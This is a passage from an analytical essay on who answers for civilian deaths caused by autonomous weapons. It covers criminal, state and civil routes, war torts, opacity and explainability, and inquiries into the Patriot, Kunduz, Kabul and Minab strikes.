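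The remaining obstacles are that the commander could not punish the weapon and might lack effective control over it, for instance if it acts too fast for anyone to stop. Human Rights Watch concedes in a note that the commander could always prevent an attack by not deploying the weapon, but argues that refusing to deploy it when no crime is foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. If no crime was foreseeable, however, it is hard to see why the commander should be convicted.

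### From "no conviction" to "no accountability"

So a war crimes court could probably convict nobody for the example strike. The mistake comes in the next step:

> No court can convict anyone for the three deaths.
> So nobody is accountable for them.

The lack of a guilty individual means a lack of accountability only if conviction is the only form of accountability. Human Rights Watch recognised in 2015 that there are other forms. *Mind the Gap* says that it focuses on personal accountability and that responsibility could be assigned to the state "relatively easily". But its subtitle, *The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots*, omits the word "personal".

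The 2025 report makes the step more openly. It explains that victims have a right to a remedy, including compensation and other reparations, and that states must provide many of these. It then concludes that autonomous weapons deprive victims of this right because operators, programmers and manufacturers are not accountable. This conclusion leaves out the duty of states that the report has just described.

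Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) likewise argues that weakened individual accountability leaves victims "without recourse" through criminal liability or command responsibility. Its next example is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims between the two states after their war of 1998 to 2000 and did not have to convict anyone to do so.

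Article 25 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, provides that the treaty's rules on individual criminal responsibility do not affect the responsibility of states. SIPRI (2022), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the law on individual criminal responsibility and the law on state responsibility as having different but complementary functions.

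### What the state owes

A state is legally responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It must then make reparation, which can include compensation, an apology and guarantees that the breach will not happen again. Whatever soldiers do as part of their army counts as the state's conduct, so in the example strike it does not matter whether the commander, the operator or a ministry official made the decisive error.

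*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) suggests that it might be fairer to treat some autonomous systems as agents of the state, much like its organs. That could help if a weapon's conduct seemed attributable to nobody. In the example strike, however, attribution is the easy part, because soldiers launched the munition on the state's behalf.

Showing a breach is the hard part. The victims' government could argue that the attacking state made it impossible to verify targets properly by buying a munition without a video link. The attacking state would reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that a reasonable mistake about a target is not unlawful. If the reply succeeds, the attacking state has committed no unlawful act and owes no reparation.

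The families also depend on their government to make the claim. That government may have lost the war, or it may give up the claim in exchange for a peace agreement or the return of prisoners.

### Discipline and lawsuits

Armies can punish carelessness that falls far short of a war crime. An operator who typed the wrong grid reference could lose her post or face a court martial. *Mind the Gap* has chapters on criminal and civil accountability but none on discipline, although most soldiers are more likely to face discipline. In the example strike, the operator entered the right settings, so she would not be disciplined. Her superiors could still suspend use of the munition and order new tests without finding anyone at fault.

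A lawsuit would let the families act for themselves. Human Rights Watch concentrates on American law because the United States leads in the technology and its legal system is unusually favourable to people who sue. Even there, the government is immune unless it has agreed to be sued. It has agreed in general, but with exceptions for policy decisions, wartime combat and events in foreign countries. All three could apply to the example strike if the United States had carried it out. After the crew of the warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the combat exception prevented relatives of the dead from suing the government and also protected the manufacturer of the ship's air-defence system.

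American courts give military contractors a further defence if they didn't conceal any known danger and built the weapon to precise specifications that the government approved. According to Human Rights Watch, the defence does not cover a standard design that the military bought off the shelf. In the example strike, the developer itself designed the munition, so it might not have this defence. But the combat exception would probably protect the developer anyway.

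If no immunity applied, the families would still have to prove that the munition was defective. A court can infer a defect when a car's brakes fail, but it can't infer one just because a weapon killed a civilian, since the law of armed conflict allows some attacks that kill civilians. The families in the example strike have a slightly stronger case, because the munition misidentified the vehicle it attacked. But the developer could answer that one wrong attack in 400 was the error rate the ministry had measured and accepted.

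The families might prefer to sue in their own country. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, made that difficult in 2012. It ruled that Germany was immune from lawsuits in Italian courts, even over serious violations of international law.

### War torts

In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a way to compensate victims of autonomous weapons, and in "War Torts" (2022) she extended it to other civilian harm. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can award damages. Under the later proposal, states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even if the act that caused it was lawful. This is strict liability, the rule in the earlier greenhouse case.

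Crootof proposes war torts because she thinks the law of armed conflict has "a built-in accountability gap", a phrase Bo quotes. Reparation depends on an unlawful act, so civilians harmed by a lawful attack have no claim to compensation. This may be true of the families in the example strike. War torts would let them win compensation without proving a breach, a defect or carelessness.

The proposal would also give the ministry a financial reason to improve the munition. If the state paid $1 million for each death, and each wrong attack killed three people, the expected cost of wrong attacks would be $7,500 per launch. A software change that halved the error rate would save $3,750 per launch, so the ministry would have a reason to make the change if it cost less than that, even if the old error rate was legal. This works only if the money comes out of the ministry's own budget, because the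 officials who choose the munition may barely notice the payments if the treasury makes them.

### Payment without condemnation

Human Rights Watch rejected no-fault compensation in 2015. It doubted that many governments would agree to pay, and questioned whether autonomous weapons were valuable enough to justify the kind of scheme that exists for vaccine injuries. Its main objection was that "compensating a victim for harm is different from assigning accountability". It argued that accountability also involves deterrence, moral blame and recognition that somebody wronged the victim.

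Since this definition includes moral blame, it rules out no-fault payment. But the families may object to such payment however accountability is defined. A judge who convicts an officer publicly declares that the officer violated the rights of the people in the lorry. An official who sends money under a no-fault rule admits no wrongdoing, and the families may feel that the state has put a price on their relatives.

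Victims' families lose something by not getting a conviction only if there was a wrongdoer. If ministry officials hid the munition's test results, compensation is a poor substitute for a trial and might even help the officials avoid one. If everybody acted reasonably, convicting an officer would mislead the families and ruin an innocent person's life. Compensation through war torts is most useful in this second situation, provided that payment does not prevent the families from pressing for a trial if evidence of wrongdoing turns up later.

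State responsibility is also a middle option between a conviction and a no-fault payment, because it requires a finding that the state broke the law. A government that acknowledges the breach and apologises gives the families some of the recognition that Human Rights Watch wants. But a finding against the state condemns it as a whole. Human Rights Watch argues that individual trials help former enemies reconcile because they avoid collective blame, and quotes the judge Antonio Cassese, who observed that trials established that not all Germans were responsible for the Holocaust. That is a good reason to prosecute guilty individuals where they exist.

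Human Rights Watch's claim about deterrence is weaker, because the same report says elsewhere that civil damages can deter, and strict liability can deter too if the people who choose the weapons are affected by the cost.

### Human soldiers' mistakes

Heller accepts that courts will sometimes be unable to convict anyone when autonomous weapons kill civilians. He denies that this is a reason to prohibit the weapons, because the same is true when human soldiers kill civilians. A bombardier is not a war criminal if he aims at a military base and an unexpected wind carries some of the bombs into a civilian area. A soldier is not a war criminal if he destroys a Red Cross ambulance that he sincerely believes is an enemy tank. Heller concludes that the accountability objection counts against autonomous weapons only if the accountability gap is larger with them than with soldiers.

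There are many such cases in real wars. *Mistakes in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with three American attacks that unintentionally killed civilians, including the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan.

Heller's comparison exposes a weakness in *Mind the Gap*, which contrasts a weapon's mistakes with a soldier's crimes. Human Rights Watch warns that a weapon could kill repeatedly during an "accountability-free period" before a commander learns that it is unreliable, whereas a court can punish a human soldier for his first crime. But if a weapon misidentifies a lorry, the human equivalent is an honest mistake, which a war crimes court would not punish either.

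The comparison works less well for discipline. A pilot who made the software's error in the farmyard case could face a court martial for negligence. Replacing the pilot with a munition removes that sanction for mistakes of this kind, because a munition cannot be court-martialled and nobody who developed or used it was careless.

The size of a gap also depends on how one measures it. Suppose that in 400 attacks human pilots wrongly hit four lorries, one of them through negligence that a court martial punishes. In the same number of attacks, the munitions wrongly hit one lorry, and nobody is punished. The pilots' gap is larger if we count unpunished wrong attacks (three against one), but smaller if we measure the share of wrong attacks that go unpunished (three quarters against all). Heller's argument is about consequences, so he should prefer the munitions. Anyone who prefers the pilots because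 a higher share of their errors is punished has to explain why one conviction justifies hitting three more lorries by mistake.

### Bo's reply

Bo agrees that courts rarely punish mistakes by human soldiers, but she does not accept that this is inevitable. She suggests that the word "mistake" can hide failures that many people contributed to. In a description she quotes from Hathaway and Khan, the analyst who estimates civilian casualties feels that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on him, the commander believes she relied on good intelligence, and everyone can conclude that somebody else was at fault.

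She also thinks it is misleading to compare soldiers with machines as if they worked separately. People label the training data and choose the target descriptions, and software proposes targets to people. An error can pass back and forth between people and software before anyone is killed. She expects criminal law to focus more on punishing failures to supervise and on which risks the accused could have foreseen.

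An offence of failing to supervise would not cover the operator in the example strike, who had no video link or recall signal. It would be useful there only if it covered the officials who bought the munition without those features. Bo herself warns against blaming whoever is nearest. She cites aviation research that found pilots continued to take the blame for accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

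Heller and Bo can both be right. Heller argues that a gap common to soldiers and machines is no reason to prohibit the machines in particular. Bo sees the gap as a reason to improve the law, and a law against reckless attacks could apply both to pilots and to commanders who launch munitions. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) agreed that lawyers must also examine how people and machines work together. He defended his comparison, insisting that a state must show that an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. He did not take up Bo's proposals for criminal law.

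### No route, or a route that nobody uses

Families can be left without redress because the law gives no route to it, or because the people who control a route choose not to use it. The table separates these two causes for the example strike.

| Route | Does the law provide it here? | Who decides whether to use it |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes trial | No, on the facts given | Prosecutors |
| Military discipline | Only if somebody was careless | Superior officers |
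| Suspending or retesting the munition | Yes | Commanders, the ministry or parliament |
| Reparation between states | Only if the strike was unlawful | The victims' government |
| Lawsuit against the state or the developer | Probably not, because of immunities | The families |
| War torts | No, since states have not adopted them | It would depend on the rules |

The families can start only the lawsuit, which immunities will probably block. Governments and armies control the routes most likely to be open, but they may have reasons not to use them. For example, a superior who approved the launches may not want a hearing about them. Bo lists a lack of political will among the reasons mistakes in war so seldom lead to accountability, and Human Rights Watch notes that trials of commanders usually depend on evidence that only their own state can supply.

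If the law provides no route to accountability, legislators or treaty negotiators have to create one, for example by making reckless attacks a crime or by adopting war torts. In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed argues for a new mechanism that could impute accountability for autonomous weapons. If a route exists but nobody uses it, a new rule may go unused too. The families would gain more from an independent prosecutor with access to the munition's records, or from a right to bring the claim themselves.

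## Does an opaque machine leave nobody able to answer?

Families who have no court to turn to can still ask why their relatives died. With an autonomous weapon, it may seem that nobody could tell them:

> Nobody can explain why the machine chose this target.
> So nobody can answer for the strike.

The first line may well be true of the example strike. Suppose the munition's recognition software is a neural network. It turns the camera image into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a score for each kind of object. If the score for armoured vehicles is high enough, the munition dives. A program, not a person, set the millions of multipliers during training, adjusting them until the scores fitted the example images. An engineer could print out every multiplier and still not know which features of the lorry produced a high score.

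Such software is opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people could sometimes understand a system in principle but not in practice, because it has too many connections to trace before a new version replaces it. In other cases, nobody could understand the system at all. Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *Deep opacity and AI*. He calls opacity shallow if the people affected don't know how a system reached its output but the institution using it could find out, standard if the experts don't know either, and deep if the experts could not possibly know.

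Much of the opacity the families would face is shallow. The ministry has the test reports, the contract and the commander's order, and could show them to the families. A spokesman who says that the software is a black box may be telling the truth about the software without mentioning these documents. Companies can disclose just as little. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) cites Virginia Eubanks's accounts of private contractors who could not or would not disclose why their software for allocating welfare benefits had failed in some American states.

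### Two ways of asking why

Müller observes that when a bank's computer rejects your credit card application and you ask why, you want a justification, not just the causes of the rejection. A reply can state the causes correctly without answering the question. In an example from *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021), someone asks a friend why he always chews with his mouth open. "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate, but "Sorry, I have a cold" is the better answer.

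The argument about the strike switches from one of these two kinds of answer to the other. Its first line is about what caused the software's output, while its second is about people, who answer for a strike by giving reasons for their decisions. Nobody in the example decided to attack the lorry, but the commander decided to send 60 munitions into that farmland, and the ministry decided to buy them. Both can give their reasons without knowing what happened inside the network, just as a doctor can justify prescribing a drug that nobody fully understands if trials have shown that it helps patients like hers.

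The families have still lost something, though, because a pilot who hit the lorry by mistake could tell them what he took it for and why, and nobody can tell them that about the munition. Opacity does not cause this loss. If the software followed a simple rule, such as attacking anything longer than six metres with a hot engine, everyone could see why it hit the lorry, but still nobody would have had a reason for hitting it.

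### What the families and a parliament could ask

The table lists ten questions about the example strike.

| Question | Who should know | Does the answer need the software's workings? |
|---|---|---|
| Why attack here, on that day? | Commander | No |
| Why use this munition and not a piloted drone? | Commander and ministry | No |
| Why search 4 square kilometres for 30 minutes? | Commander | No |
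| Did anybody watch the roads first? | Commander | No |
| Why buy a munition without a video link or a recall signal? | Ministry | No |
| Why accept one wrong attack in 400 launches? | Ministry | No, but it needs the test records |
| How many farm lorries did the training images include? | Developer | No, but it needs the training data |
| Has the army stopped using the munition? | Ministry | No |
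| Would the software make the same mistake again? | Developer | Not necessarily, since the developer can test it on similar lorries |
| Why did the software score this lorry as armour? | Perhaps nobody | Yes |

A parliament could learn a good deal about whether the ministry should have bought the munition by asking for its error rate and how many test launches that rate is based on. Suppose the ministry saw one wrong attack in 400 test launches, a rate of 0.25 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from less than 0.01 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. At 1.4 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong attack in 60 launches is 57 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent the commander assumed. Ten wrong attacks in 4,000 test launches would give the same measured rate, but the interval would narrow to between 0.12 and 0.46 per cent.

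The ministry might reply that the engineers could do no better than one in 400. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller propose that the tolerance for failure in such machines should be "as low as technologically feasible". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe that they did all anyone could expect. They compare it to medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying exclusively on doctors' opinions about what was reasonable. The objection seems right for the example strike, because the ministry would still have to explain why the munition was good enough to use near public roads, even if nobody could build a better one.

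### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap and treat opacity as only one source of them. They argue that large organisations can produce such gaps even without machines that learn. The table shows how their terms differ from the ones used here.

| Their gap | What is missing | Nearest notion here | How it might arise in the example strike |
|---|---|---|---|
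| Culpability | Somebody to blame or punish for wrongdoing | Responsibility, and accountability where a court punishes | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People able to explain their reasons and actions to one another | Answerability | The commander cannot say what she was relying on |
| Public accountability | Officials able to explain themselves to a public forum | Answerability and accountability together, as in Bovens's definition | The minister refers parliament to the developer, which pleads trade secrets |
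| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | None, though Hart's role-responsibility is close | The engineers regard civilian traffic as the army's business |

The table has no row for control because Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat its loss as one cause of the culpability gap. The row on active responsibility is forward-looking, while the other three concern what happens after a harm. Their military example of a gap in active responsibility is soldiers who know they must use a new weapon lawfully but use it unlawfully because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

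A remedy for one gap can leave the rest open. Under a no-fault scheme, such as war torts, the state would pay the families without explaining anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a company that can easily afford to pay may have little incentive to take more care, and that under such a scheme carelessness that hurts nobody costs it nothing. A parliamentary hearing could get a full account from the minister while the families, who live in another country, hear nothing. Teaching engineers to think about lorries may prevent another wrong attack, but it won't explain the one that happened. A criminal trial can even hinder an explanation, because defendants in many countries have the right to stay silent.

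Some remedies help with more than one gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that others can fairly hold a commander accountable and culpable for choosing to use a weapon that then unlawfully kills civilians, if she was properly trained and knew how unpredictable it was. Training improves her sense of her duties and removes an excuse, but only for what the training covered. It also doesn't require anyone to write to the victims' families.

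### Who must answer, and to whom

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives two reasons for wanting explanations of opaque machines. The first, which discussions usually concentrate on, is that a person using a machine should know what she is doing. The second is that the people affected by a decision, whom he calls responsibility patients, can rightly demand reasons for it. On his view, technical explanations help one person answer another.

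This lowers the technical standard, since people seldom expect a complete causal chain from each other. But whoever answers has more to do, because they must work out what the other person needs to know. Coeckelbergh suggests asking the people affected. The families of the dead, for example, might care less about shadows and pixels than about whether anybody looked at the road.

Coeckelbergh also warns that when machines make many decisions at great speed, as in some military uses, "the 'Why?' always comes too late". That is true of the munition's dive but not of the decisions that put it over the farmland, because the commander had time to think about the box and the ministry probably had months to think about the purchase.

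Tigard argues that referring people to a human proxy loses the direct exchange between whoever acted and whoever was affected. He suggests building some devices to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. An old woman whose house lights have dimmed could ask her robotic assistant why, and learn that she sleeps better if the evening starts at seven. He limits the proposal to things like household assistants and personal software, and concedes that machines cannot be answerable in the full human sense. A munition could apply a crude version of his idea by transmitting, just before impact, the class it had assigned to the target and the score. Investigators would find the data useful, but families would receive only a number from a device that never had reasons and had since been destroyed.

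Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attack the link between opacity and answerability more directly. People, they point out, often do not know why they acted as they did, and invent reasons when asked. They then compare three medical cases:

- A doctor misses a diagnosis and honestly cannot say why. She is still the one who must answer to the patient.
- A patient uploads test results to an automated system, which makes the error. A medical professional checks samples of its output but never meets patients, and she is one of a large team. Nobody knows who must answer.
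- The medical professional invented, built and runs the system alone. She understands the error no better, but she is clearly the one who must answer.

The machine is equally opaque in the second and third cases, so the difference comes from whether somebody stands in the right relation to the injured patient. In the example strike, the developer, the ministry, the commander and the operator resemble the large team. A state can fix this without any progress in computer science, by appointing someone to answer.

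Whoever is appointed to answer for the machine must be able to do so. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who must face stranded passengers although she did not cause the problem, knows no more than they do and can do almost nothing about it. An army could put a weapon's operator in the same position. She could tell the victims' families which settings she entered, but she could not answer their questions about the error rate.

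Vallor and Vierkant see a "vulnerability gap" behind such cases. In their view, people become more responsible partly by being exposed to the anger and pain of those they have hurt, and organisations that use autonomous systems shield their members from this. They admit that their solution is only partial. Exposure probably does make some officials more careful, though others respond by seeking legal protection. It cannot create the duty to answer, however, since a minister who feels nothing still owes parliament an account. Their theory of who must answer also relies on trust, such as a patient's trust in a doctor. Civilians in a war zone never placed such trust in the enemy's commander, so if she owes them an explanation, it is because she put them in danger.

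Vallor has also led a project on answerability with the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos. The University of Edinburgh's *Making systems answer* reports that the team produced a handbook for organisations in 2025 and a prototype tool meant to let people hold a dialogue about what an AI system has done. For the project, Hatherall and Sethi (2025), in *Exploring expert and public perceptions of answerability*, held four focus groups with professionals and members of the public, covering health, finance and the public sector, and found that answerability helps in some contexts. In those contexts the institution has to keep dealing with the people it has harmed, an incentive that an army at war may not have.

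### What explainable AI can add

Explainable AI is a set of techniques for showing why a system produced an output. One of them marks the parts of an image that most affected a score. Suppose it shows that the munition's software relied heavily on the shadow under the lorry. The developer could then test the software on other lorries in low sun. The ministry could forbid launches early and late in the day, and a commander who ignored that rule would then have one less excuse. The ministry could also tell the families more, including whether it had done anything to prevent a repetition.

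Many of these techniques build a simpler model that approximates the original. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) report in *Justifiability and AI* that critics dismiss the results as rationalisations after the fact. If the approximation is wrong about the shadow, the ministry will ban launches at the wrong time of day and tell the families something false.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make the best case for explainable AI in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that closing a responsibility gap often takes a human in the loop, and that she can be responsible for her decision only if she has an explanation of the system's recommendation. This is persuasive where a person acts on a recommendation about a particular case. Coeckelbergh's example is a judge who cannot explain why a program advised a longer sentence for a defendant. If the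 program's advice is her reason for the sentence, she can't justify the sentence without understanding something of the advice. An officer who approves targets from a computer's list is in much the same position. The commander in the example strike is not, because nobody gave her a recommendation about the lorry. She needed to know how the munition would behave in traffic.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call explainability "neither a sufficient nor a necessary condition" for closing the gaps. It isn't sufficient because an explanation may come late and reach only a few specialists, and because it doesn't change how organisations spread a decision over many people. Oimann and Tollon also deny that transparency would solve the responsibility gap, since they do not think missing knowledge is the whole problem. If the developer had a perfect explanation of the error but the ministry classified it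 as secret, the families would be no better off.

Explainable AI can improve an answer, but it doesn't oblige anybody to give one. States in the United Nations talks argue over whether weapons must be "explainable", but such a requirement could give an operator another box to tick on her screen without giving her any more power to stop anything. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, recommends checking whether rules on transparency and explainability support human judgement or "merely demonstrate control on paper".

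Where nobody can explain a system's individual outputs, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that the institution instead publish stable principles stating what the system is for and what it will not do, send people short letters giving reasons in plain language, and let them ask for a second look. The proposal concerns authorities and the people they govern, but an army could adopt most of it for foreign victims. With today's software, the ministry could publish the classes of target and the error rate it accepts, and each family could receive a letter with an officer's name and a way to reach an independent reviewer.

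### When the commander has no adequate reasons

A defender of the opacity argument can reply that the commander is able to speak but has nothing adequate to say. Her justification relies on the figure of one wrong attack in 400, which supports her only if the farmland resembles the test range. Nobody can tell whether it does if nobody knows which differences affect the software. The doctor who prescribes a mysterious drug has the same difficulty when her patient is unlike the people in the trial, but she usually has some idea of which differences matter.

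Wood and Rebera frame the worry as one about precautions. In their example, opaque software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human decides what happens next, she can look at the video, see that there is no weapon and correct the mistake without understanding why the software made it. If the software is part of an autonomous weapon, the same mistake may kill the person. Users cannot restrict the weapon to conditions in which it is safe, because they may not know "what mistakes could occur, or why". Coeckelbergh goes further and says that people who do not know their instrument do not, in a sense, know what they are doing. Müller similarly concludes that people who work with opaque systems cannot give the justifications that data protection requires, such as a guarantee that data are anonymous.

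This argument is much better than the one that confused causes with reasons, and it weakens the comparison between people and machines in *Find the Gap*. We may not know why a tired pilot misread a road, but we have long experience of tired pilots and can limit their hours. A network may misread a lorry in clear daylight for a reason no one would have thought to guard against.

Wood and Rebera reply that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good character, well-trained judgement and the minimum necessary knowledge of what the system does. An experienced officer may sense that a place is wrong for a weapon before she can say why. Perhaps so, but relying on this intuition in the example strike has two problems. Intuition improves through feedback, and a commander whose munitions send back no pictures may never learn which of them went wrong. Her intuition is also hard to pass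 on. Wood and Rebera stress that good judgement is difficult to write down as rules, but this makes it harder for a parliament to check, and the families can do little with the answer that the strike felt right to her.

The duty to answer remains. If the commander knew that nobody could tell whether the test figure applied to the farmland, she can say so, and the families will learn that she launched on a guess. Unless the need was desperate, that admission gives them grounds to blame her. If the ministry gave her the figure without any warning, her reasons may have been adequate, but the ministry's were not. In such cases, despite the machine's opacity, there are still people who can explain what they did, although they can't justify it.

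People can also have better reasons for relying on a network without understanding it. The ministry could have flown the munition without a warhead over busy farm roads at harvest time before the operation. If 300 lorries had passed beneath it and it had dived at none, the ministry could have been fairly confident that it would attack fewer than one such lorry in a hundred. That rate might still be far too high on a road with heavy traffic, but the commander would have known the risk before she signed.

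## What followed real mistaken strikes

In the example strike, nobody could watch the munition or call it back. More human control might also have brought the missing punishments and explanations, and official inquiries into real strikes allow a rough check of this. In Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021, people picked the target and fired at it themselves, whereas in Iraq in 2003 a computer identified the target.

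### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and, depending on the mode, either recommends an attack or launches by itself. In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another battery hit an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

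The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the shooting down of the Tornado in May 2004. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The battery also queried the Tornado's identification transponder and got no valid reply, probably because of a fault in the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

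The crew could have prevented the deaths by waiting, and the US Army could have prevented them earlier by narrowing the criteria or changing the training. The inquiry also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor. This meant that the battery was operating without its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, not that the computer was acting on its own. Without that equipment, the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace around them.

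The Hornet case involved more automation. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The officer did not order anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and launched. If this account is right, the Patriot was working as an autonomous weapon when it killed White, though not when it killed the two British airmen.

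The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its findings in January 2005. It criticised the identification equipment and the largely automatic way crews operated the system, and recommended more human oversight. It also pointed out that 41,000 allied flights and 60 Patriot units created millions of occasions on which a battery might misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could be expected to cause a death. The same reasoning applies to the commander who signs for 60 launches in the example strike.

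Neither document records a punishment or discusses what the families received. But the British document publicly explains in detail why a computer mistook an aircraft for a missile.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on the strike on 29 April 2016.

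Afghan forces had asked for an attack on a building a few hundred metres from the hospital that they believed the Taliban held. The gunship had taken off early for another emergency, without a full briefing or a list of protected sites. After somebody fired a missile at it, it moved to a wider orbit, where its targeting system directed the crew to an empty field. The crew looked for a building that matched the description they had been given and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

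Several people could have prevented some or all of the deaths. MSF had given American forces the hospital's coordinates. The gunship's crew sent their target's coordinates to headquarters shortly before firing, but nobody there noticed that they matched a site on the protected list. MSF telephoned about twelve minutes into the attack, but headquarters did not realize what was happening until the gunship had finished firing.

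Investigators concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties ranged from counselling and retraining to letters of reprimand and removal from command. None of the 16 faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. That reading of the law is contestable, as the debate about recklessness shows.

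The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. At $6,000 each, the payments for all 42 deaths would total $252,000. These were condolence payments, which a government makes without accepting a legal duty to pay. That is odd here, because investigators had found violations of the law of armed conflict, for which a state owes reparation. MSF also asked for an independent international inquiry but did not get one.

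### The car in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and some 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a Kabul courtyard. The drone's operators had followed the car for about eight hours and believed that the driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

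General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous" three days later. After journalists had identified Ahmadi, Central Command admitted on 17 September that the strike had killed only civilians, and apologised. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and in November reported errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes). Footage showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law. In December the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted his commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

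Said's full report remained classified. In January 2023 *The New York Times* published details from 66 partly redacted pages of an earlier military inquiry, which it had obtained by suing Central Command. Within minutes of the strike, analysts suspected that civilians had died, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children were dead. Milley made his remark after that assessment. The Pentagon had offered the family condolence payments and help moving to the United States, but a year after the strike many relatives were still waiting to move.

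People may or may not deserve blame for confirmation bias. Soldiers who had just lost 13 colleagues and expected another bomb had some excuse for reading too much into a man loading water containers. Whoever organised the strike cell had less excuse for not assigning anyone to argue against the prevailing theory, a role Said recommended adding.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media first reported 168 deaths, a figure the local prosecutor later lowered to 156.

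American forces were using the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit could strike a target and with what. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that Anthropic's Claude model, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Maven is a decision-support tool, not an autonomous weapon, because people decide whether to attack the targets it suggests.

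Most of what is known about Maven's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous officials. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were involved in the internal review. The sources said that military records still labelled the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites it recommended, and that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian protection mission before the war.

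An earlier report, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed the error to people working from outdated information. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since software can pass on a mistake that people made years before. But the headline conflates causing the error with deserving blame for it. Software cannot deserve blame, so ruling it out as the cause does not show that any person is to blame. Semafor's article notes that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

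Other reports suggest that better information was available. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier and wrote a note, which others missed partly because the computer systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for "expediency". The warnings appeared in the platform staff used to develop targets. If a missed note was the cause, the fault may lie with whoever ran the badly connected systems, but if staff saw the warnings and went ahead to save time, they are much more clearly to blame. Lawfare argues that sufficiently reckless individuals may be guilty of a war crime.

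Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile but not the possibility that whoever aimed at the building believed it was a military one. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

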